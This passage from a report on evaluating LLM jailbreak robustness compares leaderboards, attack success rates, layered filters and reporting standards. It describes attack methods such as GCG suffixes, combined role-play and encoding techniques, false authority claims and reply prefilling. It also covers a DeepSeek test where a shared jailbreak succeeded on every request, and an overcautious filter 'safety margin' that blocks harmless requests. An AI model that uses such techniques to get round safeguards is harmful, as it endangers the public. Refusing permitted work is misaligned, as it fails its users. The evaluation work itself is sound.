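The differences between the first three rows could be partly due to chance, since GCG draws its candidates at random and there were only 100 behaviours. Removing the system message had a much larger effect.

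White-box attacks are particularly sensitive to formatting because they compute the probability of an exact sequence of tokens. Llama 2, for example, begins every reply with an invisible token for a space. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the reply opening that GCG tries to elicit, the attack succeeded on 63% of behaviours after 250 steps, compared with 91% when they included it. The omission caused no error message, so a tester could easily have mistaken the lower score for robustness. Someone who attacks a chat product through its ordinary interface can't make this mistake, because the provider's software formats the conversation.

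The chosen opening may also be a less natural start for some models than for others. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request for a blog post and measured the probability each assigned to an agreeable opening of the kind HarmBench uses. The probability was extremely low for Circuit Breakers and other safety-trained versions, although there was nothing to refuse. GCG therefore has to raise the opening's probability further on these models, even if another opening would lead to a harmful answer just as easily.

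The effect of decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, depends on how many replies the tester collects. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to Llama 2 models at different levels of randomness. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. With 49 replies, it rose as randomness increased. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. A request with a 2% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 49 replies 63% of the time.

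Ordinary instructions in the system prompt can matter even more. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks for 50 AdvBench requests with the models in their default state, then reused them after giving the models a personality unrelated to safety, such as extravert or conscientious. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' method from 2% to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, one personality reduced the success rate of a different attack from 54% to 2%.

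At least one of the five personalities raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Chance could explain some of these increases, because the highest of five results will often exceed a single result, but a change from 1 successful request in 50 to 29 is far too large to be chance. Personality can also change the order of models. Andriushchenko and colleagues' method succeeded on 88% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B in the default state, but on 80% and 38% when both models had an extravert personality. The models always picked their most likely token and the attacks weren't adapted to the new prompts, so these rates don't show how well an attacker who knew the system prompt would do.

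Small sets of behaviours add to the uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on half of 150 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from 42% to 58%. Some studies they cite used as few as 40 behaviours, often without explaining how those were chosen.

The requests used in a study may not match the claim it makes. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, and reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the list and considered only one of the ten political requests a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Even if a judge correctly labelled every reply to such requests as an answer, the success rate would be poor evidence that the models had broken OpenAI's rules.

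## What changes when the target is a deployed product and not a bare model?

All of the white-box attacks described so far, and many of the black-box ones, targeted a model with little around it except a system prompt. In a commercial chatbot, the model is one part of a larger system. A jailbreak has to get past the other parts too, and outside testers usually can't see how any of them work.

### What surrounds the model

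Many companies run a classifier that checks each incoming message and can block it before the model starts to reply. A second classifier checks the reply before the user gets it. Some products also run checks in between. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can screen this text even if the user never sees it. Another kind of monitor uses a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise the internal states of the model that come before dangerous output.

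The technical report behind FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends all of these layers, because one can catch what another misses. For instance, if an attacker asks for an answer in code, the output classifier may not recognise it, but the hidden reasoning may still be in plain language. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and includes monitoring after release as part of it.

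A provider can monitor accounts as well as single messages, and can suspend an account after hundreds of blocked requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring covers most internal and external uses.

Providers can also change any layer without renaming the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, although researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A success rate for a product may therefore be out of date within weeks. FAR.AI states which two weeks it tested in, but it sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, so some of the jailbreaks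 it counted may have stopped working by the time the results were public.

For a harmful answer to reach the attacker, every layer has to fail on the same attempt:

P(harmful answer delivered) = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies, given that) × P(answer passes, given both).

If half of the attack prompts pass the input filter, the model complies with 20% of those, and 10% of the resulting answers pass the output filter, then 1% of attempts succeed. Each rate must be measured on what passed the previous stage, because testing each layer separately can make a product look much safer than it is. Suppose two filters, tested separately, each miss 10% of harmful material. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% gets past both, but if they miss the same material, such as text in an unusual language or cipher, 10% does.

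Extra layers of defence seem to make jailbreaking harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, probably because developers have put most of their effort into preventing misuse for bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity, as FAR.AI notes. A benchmark that averages over many topics won't show that a product is well defended on pathogens but badly defended on fraud.

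### Why gradients rarely pass through the whole product

A white-box attack on the whole product would need the gradient of the final outcome with respect to the attacker's prompt. Outsiders can't compute it because they don't have the weights of the model or the classifiers. Developers have the weights, but they still can't compute the gradient through every step.

The output classifier works on finished text, which the software produces by sampling one token at a time. Sampling blocks gradients between the classifier and the model, much as rounding the pixels did in the image defences. A filter's decision to block text also stops gradients, because the decision does not change until the filter's score crosses a threshold. The classifier may also divide text into different tokens from the main model, so swapping a single token in one may change several in the other. A human reviewer's decision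 to close an account has no gradient either.

A developer can get around some of these gaps by adding the input classifier's loss to the main model's loss and searching for a prompt that lowers both. Another option is to use the product's final output as the reward, much as REINFORCE-GCG uses a judge's score. Neither method covers account bans or human review.

Everyone else has to test the whole product as a black box, but such tests can still be demanding. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an automated attack that evades the strongest classifiers in commercial use without using gradients or classifier scores.

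### Which layer held?

A black-box test of a product measures the combined effect of its layers, so products with different defences can get the same result. Suppose product A's model complies with 1% of attack prompts and its output filter catches nothing. Product B's model complies with all of them, but its filter blocks 99% of the answers. Both have a 1% attack success rate. If somebody discovers an encoding the filter can't read, A stays at 1% and B goes to 100%.

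A tester may get the same polite refusal whether a filter or the model itself stopped the request. Some interfaces return a distinct error for filter blocks, and the testing company Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the interface from refusals by the model. But even an explicit error identifies only the layer that stopped the request. If an input filter blocked the prompt, outside testers don't learn what the model would have answered.

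FAR.AI attributes the results of the most robust products to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. That is plausible, but FAR.AI tested every product through its public interface and couldn't switch off individual layers to measure their effects. Better refusal training could also account for part of the results.

### Three public measurements

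Three organisations now publish regular comparisons that include commercial products:

| | Gray Swan | FAR.AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Chance of a break within one attempt | Cost of finding a reliable jailbreak | Mix of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| Latest results | November 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| Attacks | Private single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | Static combinations of 67 techniques | Common adversarial techniques, alongside four public tests |
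| Models | 54 | 7, including older versions | 56 |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has separate benchmarks for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its newest results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

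These percentages are for a single attempt, so they understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. He adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

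Gray Swan collects many of its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes. In one November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model's safeguards, so the average success rate per message depends heavily on who is attacking.

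FAR.AI measures how hard it is to find a reusable attack. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 basic techniques, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. After screening the attacks on small samples, FAR.AI ran the promising ones on 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

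Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI estimates that finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, finding one for either model this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

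That last figure is a statistical lower bound, so it depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how robust the models are. No successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out all adaptive attacks, including GCG and the one by Davies and colleagues, because running them against live products would have cost too much. FAR.AI says these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

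The 75% threshold may also exclude some real jailbreaks, because FAR.AI's automatic judge missed about a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed a third of each attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and wouldn't count. Ten attacks passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses must be uneven, but the count for any model is probably still too low.

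The dollar estimate also doesn't account for the chance that the provider catches the attacker during the search. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks was universal. The first screening stage sends 40 requests per attack, so an attacker who copied the procedure would send more than 600 requests about weapons or hacking before finding a universal one. On Gemini, the attacker would send about 2,200. A provider with good monitoring might close the account before then. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a forum needs only one message per request, so the provider has much less to notice.

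Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant instead to help customers choose a model. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, and combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

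### Why their rankings could differ

Gray Swan's kind of measure, which is based on how often a single attempt succeeds, can rank two products in the opposite order from FAR.AI's, which is based on universal jailbreaks. For example, a tester might try 1,000 attack prompts on the same 100 requests against each product. On product P, 20 of the prompts work on every request and the other 980 never work. On product Q, every prompt works on five of the requests. P looks safer by Gray Swan's kind of measure because 2% of attempts succeed, compared with 5% on Q. Q looks safer by FAR.AI's because it has no universal jailbreaks, while P has 20.

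The index from Artificial Analysis could rank models in a third order. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests makes up two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones makes up the rest. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones gets 89.3. One that refuses 92% and answers 98% gets 94, so it ranks higher even though it answers eight times as many harmful requests. That order may be right for a company that wants a helpful assistant, but it's wrong for a government worried about chemical weapons.

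Existing results don't yet show how often such disagreements happen. OpenAI's models did better than Google's in both FAR.AI's July test and Gray Swan's latest results. But the models come from different generations, and Gray Swan's newest reports on these two benchmarks don't include Grok or Claude.

### Products and bare models in one table

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, so its ranking compares deployed products with bare models.

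Artificial Analysis has a good reason to test open-weight models without filters, since it wants to simulate a motivated attacker and anyone who downloads a model can run it that way. But closed models are tested with their filters on, so the scores don't show which developer trained its model better. Suppose a closed model refuses 88% of harmful requests and its filters catch three quarters of the rest, so that the product stops 97%. An open-weight model that refuses 90% would score seven points lower, even though its training made it refuse more.

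The scores for open-weight models do not apply to every use of them. A business that adds its own filters will get a safer product than the ranking suggests, while a determined attacker can retrain the same model to stop refusing, which makes it far less safe. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, but this gap may come partly from the filters around closed models.

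### A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Chinese model that people can download or use through DeepSeek's own interface. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested it for FAR.AI in May 2026, before the leaderboard existed. The model refused all their requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism when they asked plainly.

They then tried three attacks that need no special expertise, and these succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area. The first was a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes. The second made a false claim of authority and took about 45 minutes, and the third inserted text at the start of the model's reply and took about 150 minutes. Each of these two succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model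 kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these weren't the empty successes that StrongREJECT's designers had worried about.

All three attacks went through DeepSeek's official interface, so they also got past any filters the company had placed there. The test can't show whether there were any.

Older benchmarks gave a very different impression. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, based on JailbreakBench with PAIR and GCG, and 84.42 for refusing harmful requests, based on StrongREJECT and HarmBench. Those tests use different requests and scoring, but a jailbreak test that a model passes more easily than a refusal test is probably weak. FAR.AI's result with a single current jailbreak was more informative about this model than either score.

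Tests that use only plain requests can miss a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks entirely. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a first run of a counter-terrorism benchmark, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each response answered a single question with no jailbreak, a setup the paper calls close to the easiest test a model could face. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have passed FAR.AI's version of such a test perfectly.

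DeepSeek could block the old jailbreak on its own service, but not on copies people have already downloaded. Other companies also host the model. Fireworks AI offers a later version, labelled 0813 (*DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*), so FAR.AI's percentages may not apply to the model Fireworks AI's customers use.

### Matching the test to the release

Which test is realistic depends on how the developer released the model:

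| Release | What an outsider can do | Most relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Retrain the model, compute gradients and leave out the filters | Fine-tuning and white-box attacks |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service | Retrain the model on their own examples through the provider | Fine-tuning through the service, and black-box attacks |
| Closed, prompts only | Send prompts and read replies | Black-box attacks on the whole product |

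For open-weight models, fine-tuning is the more serious threat because it is usually easier than finding a jailbreak. A prompt-only test, like FAR.AI's on DeepSeek, still shows what someone can do in 15 minutes without any hardware. But if an open-weight model withstands such a test, that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

A closed model with a fine-tuning service has some of the same weaknesses. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. These are old models, and providers may have tightened their checks since. A July 2025 summary on FAR.AI's *model evaluation* page concludes from related work that, until better safeguards exist, people should treat releasing any fine-tunable model as also releasing an equally capable version without restrictions.

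Unless someone steals the weights, only the developer or a trusted evaluator can run a white-box attack directly on a closed model, where it serves as a stress test. Its success rate doesn't estimate what customers could do, but it can show how much the product relies on its filters. If the bare model is easy to jailbreak, a new way to evade the filters would be much more dangerous.

### How much access should auditors get?

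External testers usually work without the weights. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave outside organisations access to its models through an interface, with settings that prevented the company from storing the content. This matters because a developer that kept the testers' prompts could train the model to refuse them. The UK AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of a model.

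In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. With access to the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks on the model, study its internal workings and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want developers to share how they built and tested the system, so that auditors know where to look for problems.

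The tampering experiments by Che and colleagues support this argument, because they used retraining to anticipate the results of an unfamiliar attack. But attackers broke Circuit Breakers with grey-box access as well as with the weights, and Davies and colleagues got past commercial classifiers without either kind of access. Full access is therefore most valuable for diagnosing weaknesses and anticipating new attacks. Skilled testers often don't need it to prove that a product is vulnerable.

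Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside auditors model weights or details of their filters. Weights are easy to copy, and whoever obtains them can remove every safeguard. A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) on the website of the evaluation organisation METR requires encryption of unreleased weights and limits on unmonitored access, even for staff. Each outside auditor with a copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. Details of the filters would also help attackers if they leaked, and could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

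Much of the disagreement goes away if auditors can use the weights without receiving a copy. A developer could let them run their own attack code on its machines and take away only the results. A smaller step would be to give them access to the model with its filters switched off, and a record of which layer blocked each request in the full product. This would let them distinguish product A from product B in the earlier example without needing gradients. Either way, the auditors would need assurance that the system they tested is the one customers use, and would have to test again when it changes.

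## How should both kinds of result be reported together?

A tester who has run templates, PAIR and GCG on the same model has three success rates, and may be tempted to average them. An invented example with ten behaviours shows why that fails:

| Attack | Access | Behaviours broken | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Black-box | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| PAIR | Black-box | 1 to 4 | 40% |
| GCG | White-box | 4 to 6 | 30% |

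The average is 30%, and the best single attack has an ASR of 40%. Between them, the three attacks broke behaviours 1 to 6, so the union ASR, the share of behaviours that at least one attack broke, is 60%. The union of the two black-box attacks is 40%. Each figure answers a different question:

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30% | How often would an attack picked at random from the three succeed? |
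| Best single attack | 40% | How far would someone get with one method for every request? |
| Black-box union | 40% | How far would someone get who can only send prompts and tries both methods? |
| Union of all three | 60% | How far would someone get who has the weights and tries everything? |

Few attackers pick methods at random, so the average is rarely useful. It can also mislead when the tester changes the list of attacks. Removing GCG would leave it at 30%, even though the tester would then miss that behaviours 5 and 6 can be elicited. Adding a fourth attack that never works would lower it to 22.5%, making the model look safer although it hadn't changed.

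The same thing happened with real results in *Risk Under Pressure*, where extra safety training for Qwen3-4B made GCG more successful and PAIR less so. The average over GCG, PAIR and templates rose slightly, from 73% to 75%, while the rate for the best single attack fell from 98% to 83%. The union would be the best guide to whether the training helped, but the published totals only narrow it down to 98–100% before the training and 83–100% after it. Testers should therefore publish which behaviours each attack broke. This would also help developers choose defences, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses.

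The union can only grow as testers add attacks, and some of that growth may be false. If a judge wrongly credits each attack with 2% of the behaviours, and these mistakes are independent, twenty useless attacks will have a union of 33%. Extra attempts can also raise the union without adding variety, as when testers run PAIR twice. A union ASR therefore means little without the list of attacks and the budget for each, and testers should fix both before they start. Comparing two models requires the same list and budgets for both.

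### Building the report

A report should name the attacker, such as a customer who can only send prompts or someone who has downloaded the weights. It should also give the exact version of the target, because robustness can vary a lot between stages of the same training process. *Risk Under Pressure* tested several stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After the stage that trains on example answers, GCG succeeded on 31% of behaviours, PAIR on 42% and templates on 50%. For the final version, two stages later, the rates were 54%, 79% and 90%. Results from the earlier version alone would have made the final one seem much safer than it was.

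A report should also state each model's settings, because they affect the results. *AI Security Leaderboard* lists how much reasoning each model did before answering, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI mostly chose high reasoning settings. If customers can choose a lower setting, attackers can too, so the results may understate what attackers could do.

Each level of access needs its own rows. The rows for attackers who have the weights should include black-box attacks, because these attackers can run those too. Single-message and multi-turn attacks should also have separate rows, because Cisco found that models rank differently under the two. Every access level needs at least one adaptive attack, or a developer could get a good score just by blocking the prompts on the list. Testers could fill the rest of the list with attacks from each category in MLCommons's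 classification, which is meant to help them justify their coverage.

For each attack, the report should give the success rate at several budgets, or its full curve against budget, and describe how much skill went into the search. In FAR.AI's test, the expert found many more universal jailbreaks for the two weaker products than random search did. Both methods tended to succeed on the same combinations of product and subject, and their success rates across the ten combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search was therefore a good way to find where these products were weak, but not to estimate how many jailbreaks an expert would find.

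The success rates also need correcting for the judge's mistakes, which means checking a sample of replies by hand in each subject area. FAR.AI's automatic evaluators missed 11.4% of the real jailbreaks in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. If they correctly flagged 10% of the replies in both areas, the true rates would be about 11% and 15%. Human labels aren't perfect either. When two FAR.AI annotators labelled the same replies, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

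Every rate needs a confidence interval. The usual formula breaks down near zero, where it suggests that a test with no successes leaves no uncertainty at all. FAR.AI uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this. For k successes in n trials, its 95% limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

If k is 0, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). For example, FAR.AI's evaluators flagged none of the 19 harmless biology replies in the hand-labelled sample as harmful, but the upper limit on their false-positive rate is still 16.8%.

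Readers also need to know what kind of variation an interval covers. *Risk Under Pressure* gives GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B as 73%, plus or minus 1 point. If its 200 behaviours were a random sample, the choice of behaviours alone would add an error of about 6 points. The narrow interval probably reflects the variation between ten runs on the same list, so it is a poor guide to how GCG would do on other requests.

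Finally, the report should say how often the target refuses harmless requests, including ones on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5, which is wider than for earlier models. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the filters block many harmless ones. If Fable 5 has a lower ASR than an older model, part of the improvement may come from this extra caution. A test might reveal this if it includes requests to analyse server logs or fix a known flaw in a program, but not if it includes only recipes and travel questions.

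The main table could look like this for an invented chat product and 200 behaviours. The product doesn't return token probabilities, so the table has no grey-box rows. The last three columns count only the successes that people confirmed by reading the flagged replies.

| Attacker and target | Attacks, with full budget per behaviour | Judge's figure | Confirmed at a tenth of the budget | Confirmed at full budget | 95% interval |
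|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, full product | Templates, static (40 prompts) | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1–6% |
| Customer, full product | Trained attacker model, adaptive (500 prompts) | 15% | 4% | 11% | 7–16% |
| Customer, full product | Union of these two | 17% | 5% | 12% | 8–17% |
| Someone with the weights, no filters | Union of the same two attacks | 44% | 19% | 35% | 29–42% |
| Someone with the weights, no filters | GCG with a judge's reward, adaptive (500 steps) | 37% | 6% | 32% | 26–39% |
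| Someone with the weights, no filters | Union of all three | 58% | 22% | 48% | 41–55% |

Below the table, the tester would add that the product refused 4% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of harmless questions about computer security.

The same two black-box attacks succeeded on 35% of behaviours without the filters and 12% with them, so this product depends heavily on its filters. GCG succeeded on another 13% of behaviours where both black-box attacks had failed. At a tenth of the budget it had added only 3 percentage points, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that white-box testing wasn't worthwhile. If the developer planned to release the weights, the report would also need a fine-tuning test.

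### When the two kinds of test disagree

If a black-box attack beats the white-box ones on the same model, the tester should suspect a weak optimiser or masked gradients. To find the cause, the tester can check the chat formatting, run the white-box attack for longer and try another objective, then optimise embeddings directly. If the embedding attack works, the gradients are useful and the token search is probably the weak part. If it fails while simple black-box attacks succeed, masked gradients become more likely, though a badly tuned embedding attack would give the same result.

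If only the white-box attack succeeds, the weakness is in the weights, but users of the product may be unable to exploit it. The tester can check by sending the finished prompts to the full product unchanged. If all the prompts behind GCG's extra 13% fail there, the report should list these behaviours as broken for someone with the weights but not for customers. This distinction doesn't apply to open-weight models. Even for a closed model, the developer has reason to fix the weakness, because someone might steal the weights or a future black-box attack might elicit the same behaviours.

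If both kinds of attack fail, the report should state how much effort went into the attacks and should not call the model secure. With no successes on 200 behaviours, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 1.9%, but this limit applies only to the attacks tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes its own results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A broken test would also make both kinds of attack fail, so the tester should run the same code on a model known to be easy to jailbreak. If the attacks fail there too, the results are not evidence about the target's robustness.

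Sometimes a change to a model helps against one kind of attack and hurts against the other, as the safety training of Qwen3-4B did. The developer should then report both effects, and claim an overall improvement only if the union fell.

### How serious is each jailbreak?

A success rate gives every behaviour the same weight, whether the model helps write a rude poem or make a nerve agent. Severity grades are meant to reflect the difference in harm. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The system is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws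 in ordinary software.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity a few months before. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the proposal to 30 June 2026, when the company brought Fable 5 back after a brief suspension over export controls. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
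- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or tasks does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

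Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now get level 0, since every scanner detects Log4Shell. A report should therefore date each severity grade, because the grade can change even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

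The scale gives a white-box jailbreak sensible scores. A suffix that only someone with the weights could compute would score low for discoverability while it stayed secret. It could still score high for ease of weaponisation, because pasting it in takes no skill. But adding up the scores can hide differences. A public trick that gives modest help may get the same total as a well-hidden one that gives expert help, though a developer would probably want to handle them differently.

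The report should give the severity grade of the most serious jailbreak alongside the union ASR, because a grade describes one technique, while a success rate describes how a model did against a list of them. A model with a single level-4 jailbreak and a union ASR of 2% may be more dangerous than one with twenty level-1 jailbreaks and a union ASR of 40%.

### What existing guidance asks for

Four sets of guidance bear on such reports, but they cover different things:

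| Guidance | What it applies to | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's severity framework | A single jailbreak | A grade based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards | A deployed model | Resistance to readily available static jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | An evaluation of safeguards against misuse | A step-by-step plan built on five principles |
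| EU code of practice, as adapted by METR | A developer's whole process for managing risk | Risk tiers, outside assessments and incident reports |

FAR.AI's standard is the most specific about attacks. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The bar is deliberately low, and according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a developer can meet it with publicly described defences that several competitors already use. Since the standard covers only static attacks, a product could pass it and still do badly in half the rows of the invented table. FAR.AI's test also uses only harmful requests, so a product that refused everything would pass.

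The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress in other parts of machine learning and should do the same for safeguards. This advice fits the first step above, because testers can't choose the right rows until they have said what misuse the safeguards should prevent and who might attempt it.

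Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. METR (2025) has turned the code's safety and security chapter into a sample framework for companies, with some additions from Californian law, and warns that the sample may not comply fully. METR's August version includes independent external assessments of models, and a review of the framework at least once a year or after any major change. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents according to their severity. An agreed scale for jailbreaks could help here, because a developer and a regulator who grade the same jailbreak differently will also disagree about the deadline.

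The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Forum's members implement and assess safeguards, and the known limitations of these methods. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

None of this is a common standard yet. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare between models, and makes seven recommendations for biology. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks than before, but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a threshold, a company can't determine from test results alone when to delay a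 release.

### What public results leave out

Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a document released with a new model. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, mostly by comparing a model with its predecessor. Readers can learn from this that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. Adding the union ASR on a shared list of attacks to the system card would fix much of this. If the developer also reran the list on the old model, readers could compare models over time as well as between companies.

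Outside testers' summaries also leave gaps. The tracker run by Gray Swan has 78 model reports and covers many models with the same benchmarks, which most system cards can't do. Its entry for Gemini 4 Neon lists the weights as closed and the results as single-attempt, which makes the attacker, target and budget clear. But with a single-attempt rate of 5.7% on chemical requests, someone who tries 20 times could have a chance of success anywhere from 5.7% to about 69%. The chance is 5.7% if the same few requests always succeed and the rest never do, and about 69% if every attempt has the same independent chance. Reporting the success rate for 20 attempts as well would remove this uncertainty.

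FAR.AI's July 2026 report does better by giving model versions, test dates, its judge's error rates by subject, and intervals for the number of jailbreaks. It mainly omits adaptive attacks and harmless requests. It couldn't include white-box rows because all seven models were closed, and only their developers could have supplied those results.

### When a decision needs one number

A company choosing between two products, or an official deciding whether to allow a release, may object that a six-row table doesn't give them an answer. More detail can make this worse. Xu and colleagues propose Security Cube, a framework with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges. They report that results from several measures often contradict conclusions based on the ASR alone. That is a good reason for researchers to use them, but few buyers would know how to use fourteen numbers.

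The index from Artificial Analysis gives a single score, but its fixed weights can't suit both a hospital and a weapons inspector. Someone making a decision needs a yes or no more than a single score, and a set of limits can provide that without adding up unlike quantities. For instance, a company might buy a product only if the upper end of the interval for the black-box union is below 20% and the product refuses less than 10% of harmless requests in the company's own field. The invented product passes the first test, with 17%, but it refuses 30% of harmless security questions, so it would suit a travel agency but not a security firm. A government deciding whether the same developer may publish the weights would look at the 48% and at the results of fine-tuning. FAR.AI suggests that governments could similarly make its minimum standard a condition for public contracts.

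If a headline has room for only one figure, it should be the union ASR for the attacker who matters most to the decision, with the budget next to it. A headline such as "Customers broke 12% of behaviours with up to 540 prompts each" is hard to misread.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

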